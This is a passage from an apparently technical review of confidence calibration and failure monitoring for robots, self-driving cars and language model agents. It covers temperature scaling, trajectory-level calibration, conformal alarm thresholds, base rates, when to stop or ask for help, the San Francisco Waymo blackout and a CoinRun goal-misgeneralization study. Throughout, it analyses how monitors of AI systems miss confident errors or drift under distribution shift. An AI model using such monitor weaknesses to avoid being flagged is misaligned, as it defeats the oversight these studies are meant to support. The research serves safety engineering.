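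| Too large | Too small | 95% | 56.9 s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Too large | Too large | 67% | 47.1 s | 0.76% | 4.8% |

The collision rate is the share of time steps in which the robot came within 80 centimetres of a pedestrian. When the planner was overconfident about pedestrians, this rate was more than 50 times the predicted risk, so plans that were predicted to stay within the safety limit exceeded it.

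When the planner was underconfident about pedestrians and overconfident about the robot's own position, the robot reached its goal most often but took about ten seconds longer. This delay is a mild form of the freezing robot problem, in which the planner rates every path as too risky and the robot barely moves.

With both uncertainties too large, the robot sped up instead of becoming more cautious, and its success rate fell from 95% to 67%. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution. Suppose the robot's path will occupy one square metre, and a pedestrian is equally likely to be anywhere in a two-square-metre area that includes it. The chance of a collision is 50%. If the planner enlarges that area to 20 square metres, the chance it calculates falls to 5%. A planner with a 10% limit on collision risk would then go ahead, even though its estimate of the pedestrian's position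 is less certain.

The link between calibration and safety is less simple than these cases suggest. Even with the most cautious setting, the predicted collision rate was less than half the actual rate. With the default settings, the robot reached its goal in 78% of runs, fewer than when both uncertainties were too small. The experiment shows that miscalibration can make a planner reckless or slow, but it doesn't show that better calibration always improves performance.

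### Temperature scaling

The best-known repair is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for calibrating classifiers. A network computes a raw number zᵢ for each option and converts these numbers into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides them all by one constant, T:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and a T below 1 concentrates it on the most likely option. Engineers who have only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1.

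With T = 2, the earlier example's action probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08. The same action is still the most probable, but the entropy rises from 0.24 bits to 1.15. A monitor with a threshold of 1 bit would have allowed the action before and would now stop it, so engineers must reset an entropy threshold whenever they change the temperature.

Engineers choose the value of T that gives the highest probability to the known outcomes of cases the network was not trained on. For the 110-layer network, this reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any of its answers.

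The calibration cases must resemble those the system will meet in use. Guo and colleagues assume that both sets come from the same distribution. A temperature fitted to correct a network's overconfidence on sunny roads may be wrong in snow.

The calibration cases must also include some mistakes. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that if the option the system rated most likely was right in every calibration case, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the system completely certain. This can easily happen when failures are rare. If a robot fails in 2% of its runs, there is a 36% chance that 50 calibration runs will include no failures. The repair would then increase overconfidence. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

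Temperature scaling cannot make an uninformative score informative. If the only outcomes are success and failure, it never changes how the runs rank, so AUROC stays the same. With more than two options, it keeps their order at each moment but can change how moments compare with each other. Suppose one moment has two options with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and another has one option at 0.5 and five at 0.1 each. The most likely option has a higher probability at the first moment, but with T = 0.5 the top probabilities become 0.60 and 0.83, so the order reverses. However, T is the same at every moment, so it adds no information about which moments are dangerous.

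Language model agents may need recalibration more than the models they are built on, because most agents depend on reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning. Mattei and Loureiro note that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training, but that both of these can disrupt that calibration.

### From single steps to a whole run

Temperature scaling corrects the confidence of one prediction at a time, but a run may involve dozens of actions, and accurate confidence in each one does not determine the chance that the whole run succeeds. If an agent takes ten steps with accurate 95% confidence in each, and a single wrong step ruins the run, it will succeed in about 60% of runs when errors are independent and 95% when they all fall in the same runs.

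- If the errors are independent, the run succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.
- If all the errors fall in the same runs, 5% of runs go wrong at every step and the other 95% succeed.
- If no run has more than one error, half of the runs fail.

The agent is perfectly calibrated at every step in all three cases. Lin and colleagues give the exact relationship for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂:

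P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two results. It is zero when errors are independent and positive when they tend to occur together.

In practice, errors cluster. Lin and colleagues tested agents on ALFWorld, a simulated set of household tasks, and counted a step as right if it did not take the agent further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the individual steps gave a 49% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, but the real figure was 62%. For 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Agents can also recover from a wrong step, in which case the product predicts task success even less well.

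Multiplying an agent's stated confidences across steps also compounds its overconfidence. If an agent is right 70% of the time at each of four independent steps but reports 90%, the product of its confidences is 66% while its true chance of getting all four right is 24%, so a 20-point gap at each step becomes a 42-point gap overall. When Lin and colleagues tested chains of four questions, ECE rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains.

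### Late overconfidence in language model agents

An agent can instead be asked directly for the chance that its whole run will succeed. Lin and colleagues propose trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) to judge such forecasts. The agent gives a forecast at each checkpoint, which was every step in their tests. TC-ECE applies the ECE formula to all the forecasts, comparing each with the run's final outcome.

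They tested four models. Two answered 300 HotpotQA questions in up to six steps, and two attempted ALFWorld tasks in up to 50. For comparison, a simple baseline predicted success from the step number alone. In the table, a positive gap means that the average forecast was higher than the actual success rate:

| Model and task | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run | AUROC, agent's forecast | AUROC, step number |
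|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −9.6 points | +28.6 points | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +24.5 points | +60.8 points | – | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −11.7 points | +42.0 points | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | +30.1 points | +83.2 points | 0.29 | 0.77 |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. On ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early, so most of the runs still going after 40 steps will fail. The agents' forecasts did not fall enough to reflect this, so a monitor that relied on them would raise too few alarms in these long runs, where alarms are most needed.

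A single score for the whole run can hide this pattern. For Qwen2.5-32B, forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel when all steps are pooled. Lin and colleagues corrected the forecasts with one curve fitted to all steps together, which lowered TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028. That score looks almost perfect, but the late overconfidence was nearly unchanged. They therefore recommend reporting the signed gap separately for each part of the run.

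On HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs clearly better than the step number did, but the difference for Qwen2.5-32B was too small to tell which was better. On ALFWorld, the step number ranked runs much better than both models' forecasts did, and Llama's forecasts tended to be higher in runs that later failed.

Recalibrating Llama's forecasts made them accurate on average but useless for choosing which runs to stop. The forecasts were in the wrong order and the correction could not reverse it, so it gave nearly the same forecast, about 11%, at every step. TC-ECE fell from 0.650 to less than 0.001, the best calibration of any forecast tested for that model, but AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

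On HotpotQA, 25 labelled runs improved calibration in about three-quarters of trials, and 200 improved it almost every time, but adding more labels did not improve the ranking.

Knowing how to correct one kind of confidence also doesn't show how to correct another. On ALFWorld, both models' confidence in their next step was too low throughout the run, while their forecasts for the whole task were far too high.

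### Confidence during a robot's task

Robot policies have a similar mismatch between confidence in a movement and the chance of completing the task. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged the probabilities of the tokens in each action and used this average as the predicted chance of success. They tested four models (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on LIBERO, with 500 runs for each set of ten tasks.

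OpenVLA's calibration improved sharply between the start of a run and about the halfway point, then levelled off or worsened. UniVLA's followed a similar pattern. At the start, the robot has little information about how the task will unfold. Near the end, a policy may still assign high probability to its next movement after a failure that it cannot undo, such as knocking over a bottle. This suggests that a monitor should rely on confidence most in the middle of a task. The monitor would have to estimate progress during the run, since Zollo and Zemel worked out the halfway point after each run had ended.

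Averaging a robot's confidence over all the steps so far improved its Brier score but generally worsened its ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Unlike ECE, it measures both calibration and how well the predictions separate successes from failures. With averaging, the robot was less confident in failed runs than in successful ones, but its confidence in the failed runs was still far too high.

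Zollo and Zemel also tested two repairs. One was a prompt ensemble, in which a language model rewrites the instruction in 20 ways and the system averages the policy's confidence over all of them. The robot still follows the original instruction. This reduced OpenVLA's ECE by up to about 40% and needed no labelled runs. The gains were smaller for the other models, and two of MolmoAct's four calibration measures got slightly worse.

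The other repair extends Platt scaling, which replaces a confidence c with σ(ac + b). The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and a and b are fitted to labelled runs. Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate a and b for each dimension of the movement, because ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions. With 100 labelled runs, this consistently lowered ECE, in some cases by almost 20%.

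All of these tests took place in simulation, on tasks the models had been fine-tuned for. Gu and colleagues found that OpenVLA's token entropy ranks runs no better than guessing, so a better calibrated average of the same token probabilities may still not identify which runs will fail.

### Temporal-difference calibration

Temporal-difference calibration goes further than rescaling a policy's confidence, because it trains a separate network to forecast success. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, describe a small network that takes the record of a run so far and predicts the chance that the run will succeed. The record can consist of the policy's action probabilities or its internal activations. Training works as follows:

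1. Engineers record runs and label each one a success or a failure.
2. The network makes a prediction at every step of a recorded run.
3. Training moves each prediction towards the prediction for the next step.
4. It moves the last prediction towards the actual outcome, 1 or 0.
5. A second copy of the network supplies the next-step predictions. Engineers update this copy only occasionally, so that the targets stay steady.

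The quantity that training minimises is

loss = Σ (f(hₜ) − f⁻(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

where hₜ is the record up to step t, f is the network, f⁻ is the second copy, T is the last step and y is the outcome. The sum runs over every step except the last.

Suppose the predictions in a failed run are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. If both copies agree, the terms are 0.2², 0.5² and 0.2², so the second prediction, made just before the sharpest drop, gets the largest correction. Comparing every prediction directly with the outcome would give 0.9², 0.7² and 0.2², so the first prediction would get the largest correction, even though nothing may have gone wrong by then.

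The method also combines information from different runs. If robots that have grasped a cup later succeed 80% of the time, training moves the predictions for earlier steps towards 80%, even in a run where the robot later drops the cup by chance. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that the forecast with the lowest expected Brier score is the value function from reinforcement learning. This function gives the expected future reward, which here equals the chance of success. A standard method for learning value functions can therefore also produce calibrated forecasts.

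The table shows results on tasks left out of training, for networks that used only action probabilities. "Outcome" means that every prediction was trained directly on the final result, and "TD" means temporal-difference training:

| Policy and test | Brier score, outcome → TD | AUROC, average entropy so far | AUROC, outcome | AUROC, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.206 → 0.197 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
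| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.344 → 0.192 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.152 → 0.107 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.158 → 0.141 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.243 → 0.228 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Temporal-difference training improved the Brier score in every test, but by widely varying amounts. The score of 0.228 on the Franka arm was only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored, since half of the recorded runs were failures. The effect on ranking was less consistent for networks that used internal activations. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied the training to one version of SAFE, AUROC rose in three of six tests and fell in the other three.

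These results are consistent with the rule that recalibration cannot create a ranking. Entropy was close to guessing and the trained networks reached AUROCs of up to 0.83, but the networks do not rescale entropy. They use the separate action probabilities from the whole run and learn from labelled failures which patterns matter. For example, if human demonstrators opened and closed an empty gripper at random, a policy that imitates them will be uncertain about the gripper whenever it is empty. This raises the entropy without affecting the task, and a trained network can learn to ignore it. Like SAFE, though, the method requires engineers to collect failed runs.

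The forecast can also help a robot choose its actions. When the predicted chance of success was low, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues sampled several possible actions from the policy, simulated the result of each, and chose the one with the best forecast. This raised OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO by 15%, but the method needed an accurate simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

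## Can an alarm threshold set in one setting be used in another?

Conformal prediction lets engineers set an alarm threshold using only the monitor's scores on past runs, without assuming that its probabilities are accurate. It guarantees a chosen false alarm rate as long as new runs resemble the old ones. A new task, a software update or a change in the weather can void that guarantee. Even when the guarantee holds, the right threshold depends on how often failures happen and on the consequences of a stop, which both differ greatly between a car, a robot arm and a software agent.

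### The recipe

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Engineers record n successful runs and note the highest score in each.
2. They sort these n values from lowest to highest.
3. They choose an acceptable false alarm rate α and calculate (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. The value at that rank becomes the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm in any new run whose score goes above it.

With 19 runs and a 5% false alarm rate, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the old ones, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of exceeding the threshold.

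Ten runs are too few for a 5% false-alarm rate. The rank is 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, which rounds up to 11, and there is no eleventh value. The recipe then sets the threshold at infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. If engineers use the highest of the ten values instead, a new successful run has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9.1%) of exceeding it. Apart from a threshold that never triggers, no threshold based on n runs can certify a rate below 1/(n + 1), so a 1% rate takes at least 99 runs and a 0.1% rate takes 999.

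The "+1" matters when there are few runs. With 20 recorded values, a new run has a 2 in 21 (9.5%) chance of exceeding the 19th-lowest, even though only 5% of the recorded values are above it. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a robot failure detector, leaves out this kind of correction and treats its error rate as approximate.

It also matters that the recipe uses the highest score in each run. If engineers instead set a separate 5% threshold for each of 20 time steps, and the steps were independent, 64% of successful runs would trigger at least one false alarm. Römer and colleagues got their best results with separate thresholds of this kind, which their proof doesn't cover. These caught about 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successful runs. The two types of threshold that the proof does cover flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs, but caught only 59% and 72% of failures. Even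 those false alarm rates were above the targets of 1–10%, probably because many test runs took place in altered conditions.

### What the guarantee covers

The usual guarantee limits false alarms on new successful runs that resemble the successful runs used to set the threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), for example, offers this guarantee for a monitor of vision-language-action models. The guarantee does not limit missed failures. A monitor that gave random scores would have the same guarantee, and with a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it would raise an alarm in 5% of successful runs and 5% of failed ones.

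The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With 19 runs, the true false alarm rate exceeds x only if all 19 scores happen to fall below the level that a share x of successful runs exceed. The probability of that is

(1 − x)¹⁹

For x = 10%, this gives 13.5%, so about one in seven teams that followed the recipe correctly would get more than twice the false alarm rate they wanted.

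The guarantee also does not ensure that false alarms are spread evenly. A monitor can keep its overall false alarm rate to 5% while raising none on most tasks and a great many on one, or while raising nearly all of them during a few hours of heavy rain.

### How new runs stop resembling old ones

The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of old and new runs makes no difference to the probabilities. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists ordinary changes that break this condition for a two-armed robot: different surroundings, different operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors. A change in weather also breaks it for a car. If rain raises the scores of safe drives as well as dangerous ones, a threshold set on dry roads will stop cars that are driving safely.

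A new task can make the old threshold wrong, and it can also make the monitor worse at ranking failures above successes, which changing the threshold cannot fix. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) replayed 434 recorded runs by four vision-language-action models on real robot arms. Partway through each sequence, they switched to another task and a version of the policy fine-tuned for it. The average AUROC of a monitor fitted to the first task fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

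A threshold calibrated for a language model can become unreliable when only the model's settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models on multiple-choice and classification tasks. They used conformal prediction, which applies a calibrated threshold to select a set of options that should include the right one 90% of the time. For each model and task, they varied the temperature and the quantisation (the precision with which the model's numbers are stored). In one test, they ran the models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult question set, with 4-bit storage and a temperature of 0.5. When the thresholds were calibrated with those same settings, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time. With thresholds from the 11 other combinations of settings, they included it 63.9% of the time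 on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

For example, suppose the set includes every option with a probability above 0.25, and the right answer has a probability of 0.3 while two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.1. Halving the temperature changes these probabilities to about 0.20, 0.78 and 0.02. The right answer drops out of the set, although the model still ranks the options in the same order.

It is hard to predict how much coverage will drop. MobileActions is the benchmark closest to an agent's work because the model must choose function calls, and average coverage there stayed within a few points of the target. Calibrating under all 12 combinations and keeping the most cautious threshold restored the target coverage in nearly every case, but it made the prediction sets larger, which would mean more requests for help from a robot or an agent.

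Other agents can cause a similar shift. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated a model while it answered alone, then showed it other agents' answers to the same questions. When those agents all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%.

Some shifts between settings can at least be detected. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) applied thresholds set on one collection of network attacks to another. On the new data, 96–100% of the prediction sets were empty, because no option had a high enough confidence score to meet the threshold. Empty sets are rare when new inputs resemble the old ones, so engineers could notice the problem before anyone had labelled the new data.

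The monitor's interventions can also break exchangeability, because nobody sees how a stopped run would have ended. For example, engineers might recalibrate every month using only the successful runs that the monitor allowed to finish. With the first threshold, the monitor stops the 5% of would-be successes with the highest scores. These are missing from the next month's data, so the new threshold is set to stop the top 5% of what remains, and the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. After ten recalibrations it would be 43%, even though neither the robot nor its surroundings had changed. Letting a random sample of flagged runs continue would avoid this, but it is safe only where a failure would be harmless.

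### Thresholds that adapt

An adaptive threshold moves as results come in. Jadhav and colleagues update theirs after each successful run:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (A − α)

A is 1 if the run triggered a false alarm and 0 if it didn't. With a step size η of 0.05 and a target α of 10%, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a successful run with no alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one in ten successful runs triggers an alarm.

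This rule has a guarantee that doesn't need exchangeability. After N successful runs, the overall false alarm rate is within 21/N of the target, however the scores change. The bound is loose at first, at 21 percentage points after 100 successful runs, but tightens to about 2 after 1,000. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, and it applies only to the false alarm rate over the whole history, so a week with many false alarms can be offset by a year with few.

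Jadhav and colleagues tested the rule in simulation while changing the light, the objects, the camera position or the wear on the robot. The false alarm rate was 8–9% on each set of tasks, compared with 8–23% for SAFE's fixed threshold. But it rose to 19–37% when light and objects changed together. Between 45% and 78% of runs failed in these tests, which left fewer successes for updating the threshold. The rule performed much worse when it also updated the threshold after failures, because every correct alarm then raised the threshold as if the alarm had been false. False alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures, compared with 94% under the original rule.

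They also refitted the last layer of the monitor's network after every run, using the run's outcome, to repair the ranking. On the real arms, this made no difference in the first ten runs after a switch. By runs 21–30, the AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the unchanged monitor. For its first ten or so runs on a new task, a robot would therefore have a monitor that was little better than chance. Jadhav and colleagues report no false alarm rate for the real arms, because they had only five calibration runs per sequence. The lowest false alarm rate that five runs can guarantee is 1 in 6, so they set the target for the real arms at 50% instead of the 10% used in simulation.

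### Limiting missed dangers instead

A guarantee against missed dangers requires examples of danger, which a simulator can provide for a car. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* describes a monitor that checks each planned path before the car follows it. A vision-language model receives the camera image with the path drawn on it, and a small classifier uses the model's internal activations to estimate the probability of a collision within 2.5 seconds.

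The method calibrates safe and unsafe paths separately. An unsafe path's score is 1 minus its estimated collision probability, so the score is high when the classifier mistakes a dangerous path for a safe one. With 19 unsafe examples and a limit of 10% missed, the threshold is the 18th-lowest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.7, the monitor must raise an alarm whenever the estimated collision probability is 0.3 or more. It will then miss a new unsafe path that resembles the examples at most 10% of the time.

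The method also adjusts the threshold to the scene by giving more weight to examples that look similar to the current image. This adjustment has no guarantee by itself, so a separate group of examples supplies a correction. The table shows the results with two vision-language models, Qwen and Cosmos, and a target of 90% of unsafe paths flagged:

| Calibration | Unsafe paths flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) | Safe paths flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) |
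|---|---|---|
| By scene only | 70.9% / 66.7% | 15.4% / 11.9% |
| By label only | 77.5% / 80.5% | 27.7% / 30.4% |
| By scene and label | 89.6% / 88.4% | 51.8% / 44.5% |

The full method came close to its target, mostly by accepting more false alarms. Balanced accuracy is lower in the bottom row than in the top row, at 0.69 against 0.78 for Qwen. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to this test, because frames from one drive resemble each other and the test scenarios differed from the calibration scenarios. The method also required thousands of unsafe frames, which are feasible to produce in a simulator but much harder to produce with a robot in a real kitchen or an agent with access to a company's files.

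### Base rates

The same recall and false alarm rate can make an alarm trustworthy in one setting and nearly meaningless in another. If a share π of runs fail, then

share of alarms that are correct = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

For a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, 100,000 runs would produce these alarms:

| Runs that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
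|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27,000 | 3,500 | 89% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

Research tests tend to resemble the top row because researchers need failures to study and often cause them on purpose. In the driving test above, 16% of the frames were unsafe, and about 25% of the alarms with Qwen were correct. If only one path in a thousand were unsafe, about one alarm in 580 would be correct.

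For half of the alarms in the bottom row to be correct, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.09% without lowering recall. Certifying that rate with the conformal method would take about 1,100 successful runs.

### When a stop is worth its cost

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth obeying. Let p be the probability of harm if the system continues, H the cost of that harm and S the cost of stopping. Continuing has an expected cost of p × H. If stopping always prevents the harm, it costs S. The system should therefore stop when

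p × H > S, or equivalently p > S / H

An alarm that is correct 1.8% of the time passes this test if the harm is at least 57 times as bad as the stop.

In many cases, stopping does not reliably prevent the harm. If it works with probability e, the condition becomes p × e × H > S. For an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, as in the Tempe crash, e is close to zero.

The costs in the next table are invented, but they show how far apart the thresholds can be:

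| Situation | Cost of stopping | Cost of harm | Stop if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on an empty side street | 1 | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Car in fast motorway traffic | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Robot arm carrying a wooden block | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Robot arm carrying a full kettle past a person | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Agent deleting a file that has a backup | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Agent deleting the only copy of a database | 1 | 100,000 | 0.001% |

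The risk of stopping a car depends on where it is, since a car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind. Slowing down or pulling over can be better than stopping or carrying on. Stopping a robot arm usually does little harm, so its threshold depends mainly on how serious the harm from continuing would be. An agent about to delete data has the easiest choice, because the data stay as they are while it waits and a question takes the user a few seconds. If the deletion can't be undone, the agent should ask even when it is only slightly uncertain.

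The rule needs a calibrated probability of harm, which neither an entropy score nor a conformal threshold provides. A conformal threshold sets the same false alarm rate, say 5%, for the block and the kettle, although by these figures a stop is justified for the kettle at a risk 5,000 times lower. So engineers would have reason to change the threshold between settings even if the scores had exactly the same distribution in both.

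### A robot that asks for help

Asking a person is often much less disruptive than abandoning a task. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. A language model proposes several next steps, and the robot asks if more than one clears a cut-off.

The cut-off comes from 400 example situations in which a person has marked the right option. Each situation's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in that option. Conformal prediction is used to calculate a value q from these scores. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q.

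Unlike the usual guarantee for robot monitors, KnowNo's limits how often the right option is missing from the set. It therefore also limits how often the robot makes a wrong plan, as long as the person answers correctly. It doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help. Ren and colleagues also tightened the cut-off so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular 400 examples they collected, not just on average over possible collections.

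In a plan with several steps, the robot's action at one step affects what it sees at the next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences and score each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in the right option at any step. If that confidence is 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 over three steps, the sequence scores 0.3.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target of 75% correct plans, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The uncalibrated method in the table uses the same confidences, but it selects options from the most likely down until their confidences add up to a chosen total. They set that total so that both methods would produce correct plans equally often.

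| Test | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| | Uncalibrated | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| | Uncalibrated | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |

KnowNo met both targets for planning and asked for help less often than the uncalibrated method, but it still asked in most trials, partly because the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were correct but only 76% of tasks succeeded, because the robot sometimes missed its grasp or failed to see an object, and the guarantee doesn't cover those errors.

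A poorer language model makes the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, it favoured options D and E regardless of their content. KnowNo still reached the planning target, and its guarantee still held, because they recalibrated it for the new model. But the rate of requests for help rose from 67% to 86%, so a person had more questions to answer.

More recent work tries to predict whether help will be useful. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a policy on past missions to request help when a robot is unlikely to make progress alone and a person is likely to improve matters. This resembles the cost rule with the factor e included. Twenty people each supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while also checking images of objects it had detected:

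| Type of alert | Alerts in ten minutes | Area explored | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 569 m² | 51.5 |
| Fixed threshold | 17.0 | 596 m² | 43.8 |
| Learned policy | 10.7 | 678 m² | 39.5 |

The fixed threshold triggered an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had found no new area for 10, so the study did not test uncertainty scores. It does show that fewer, better-timed requests can improve results. Jiang and colleagues leave to future work the case of several robots competing for one operator's attention.

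### When hundreds of cars ask at once

A city-wide version of that case occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut left nearly a third of the city without electricity. Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission details the backlog of confirmation requests described earlier. A car that requests confirmation at a dark signal waits until a remote worker answers. Some signals failed from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

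Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the others. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so it doesn't measure the effect of the confirmation requests alone.

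The delays also affected emergency services. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, cites three events in which driverless vehicles directly affected the fire department's response. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo acknowledged that the surge also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. Emergency crews who needed a car moved therefore had to wait for remote staff who were already overwhelmed.

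A queue can build up quickly when requests have a common cause. Suppose 800 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is 6.7 hours of work per hour, which 20 remote workers can easily handle. If a power cut makes each car ask six times an hour, the work rises to 40 hours per hour. After one hour, a new request would wait about an hour.

A false alarm guarantee doesn't protect against a surge, because it limits the average rate of false alarms and not how many arrive together. The cost rule also changes during a surge. A car that waits ten seconds for an answer causes little disruption, but one that blocks a junction for several minutes delays everyone behind it, including other driverless cars. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote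 system handles each car separately.

Waymo says it adopted the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, that they worked during smaller outages, and that it is now refining them to suit its current scale. So a rule can stop working because the fleet has grown, even if each car behaves as before. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need to ask less often. Knowing about the outage helps a car confirm that the signal is off, but the car still can't be sure whether a driver approaching from the left will stop.

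## Why do systems act wrongly with high confidence, and can a monitor catch it?

A confident error is a wrong or unsafe action to which the system assigns high probability. Suppose a system is clearly uncertain about 60% of its unsafe actions, and a monitor catches all of those. The system takes the other 40% with the same low uncertainty as its safe actions, so the monitor flags them only as often as it flags safe ones:

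recall = 0.6 + 0.4 × false alarm rate

With a false alarm rate of 5%, the monitor catches 62% of all unsafe actions but only 5% of the confident ones. To catch 90% of all unsafe actions, it would have to stop 75% of the safe ones. Its AUROC could still be 0.80, higher than most results for language model agents. Recalibration can't help because it can't separate actions with the same score.

### The agent that ran past the coin

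CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In the original levels, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent can earn the full reward by running right and ignoring the coin. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, an agent trained on the original levels jumps over it and continues to the right-hand wall. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only under training conditions.

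Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether the agent's uncertainty could reveal the problem. They trained one agent on the original levels and an "expert" agent on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 of the altered levels, and whenever its uncertainty crossed a threshold, the expert chose its next move. A run earned 10 points if the agent reached the coin and none otherwise. They tried five measures of uncertainty:

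- the probability of the most likely action
- the raw score of that action, before the network converts scores into probabilities
- the probability of the action the agent actually chose
- the raw score of the chosen action
- the entropy of the action distribution

Each threshold was a percentile of the agent's top probabilities in the original levels. For example, one threshold made the agent ask for help whenever its top probability fell below the 20th percentile. In the altered levels, the agent asked about 20% of the time, and other percentiles matched just as closely. Moving the coin therefore barely changed how often the agent was uncertain.

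All five measures led to better results than never asking for help, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin, possibly because levels had always ended at the wall in training and now they didn't.

An agent that asked for help equally often but at random moments did significantly better. The gain over never asking therefore came from the expert's moves, not from good timing. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked because they were spread over the whole level, so the expert could guide the agent before it passed the coin. Each request also gave the agent only one expert move, so after asking at the wall, it could turn back to the right.

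Deep SVDD, a novelty detector, learns to map familiar observations close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. When it used the raw game images, it barely beat the uncertainty measures, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. When it used the agent's internal features, it did about as well as random requests, but its requests were not correlated with the coin's appearance.

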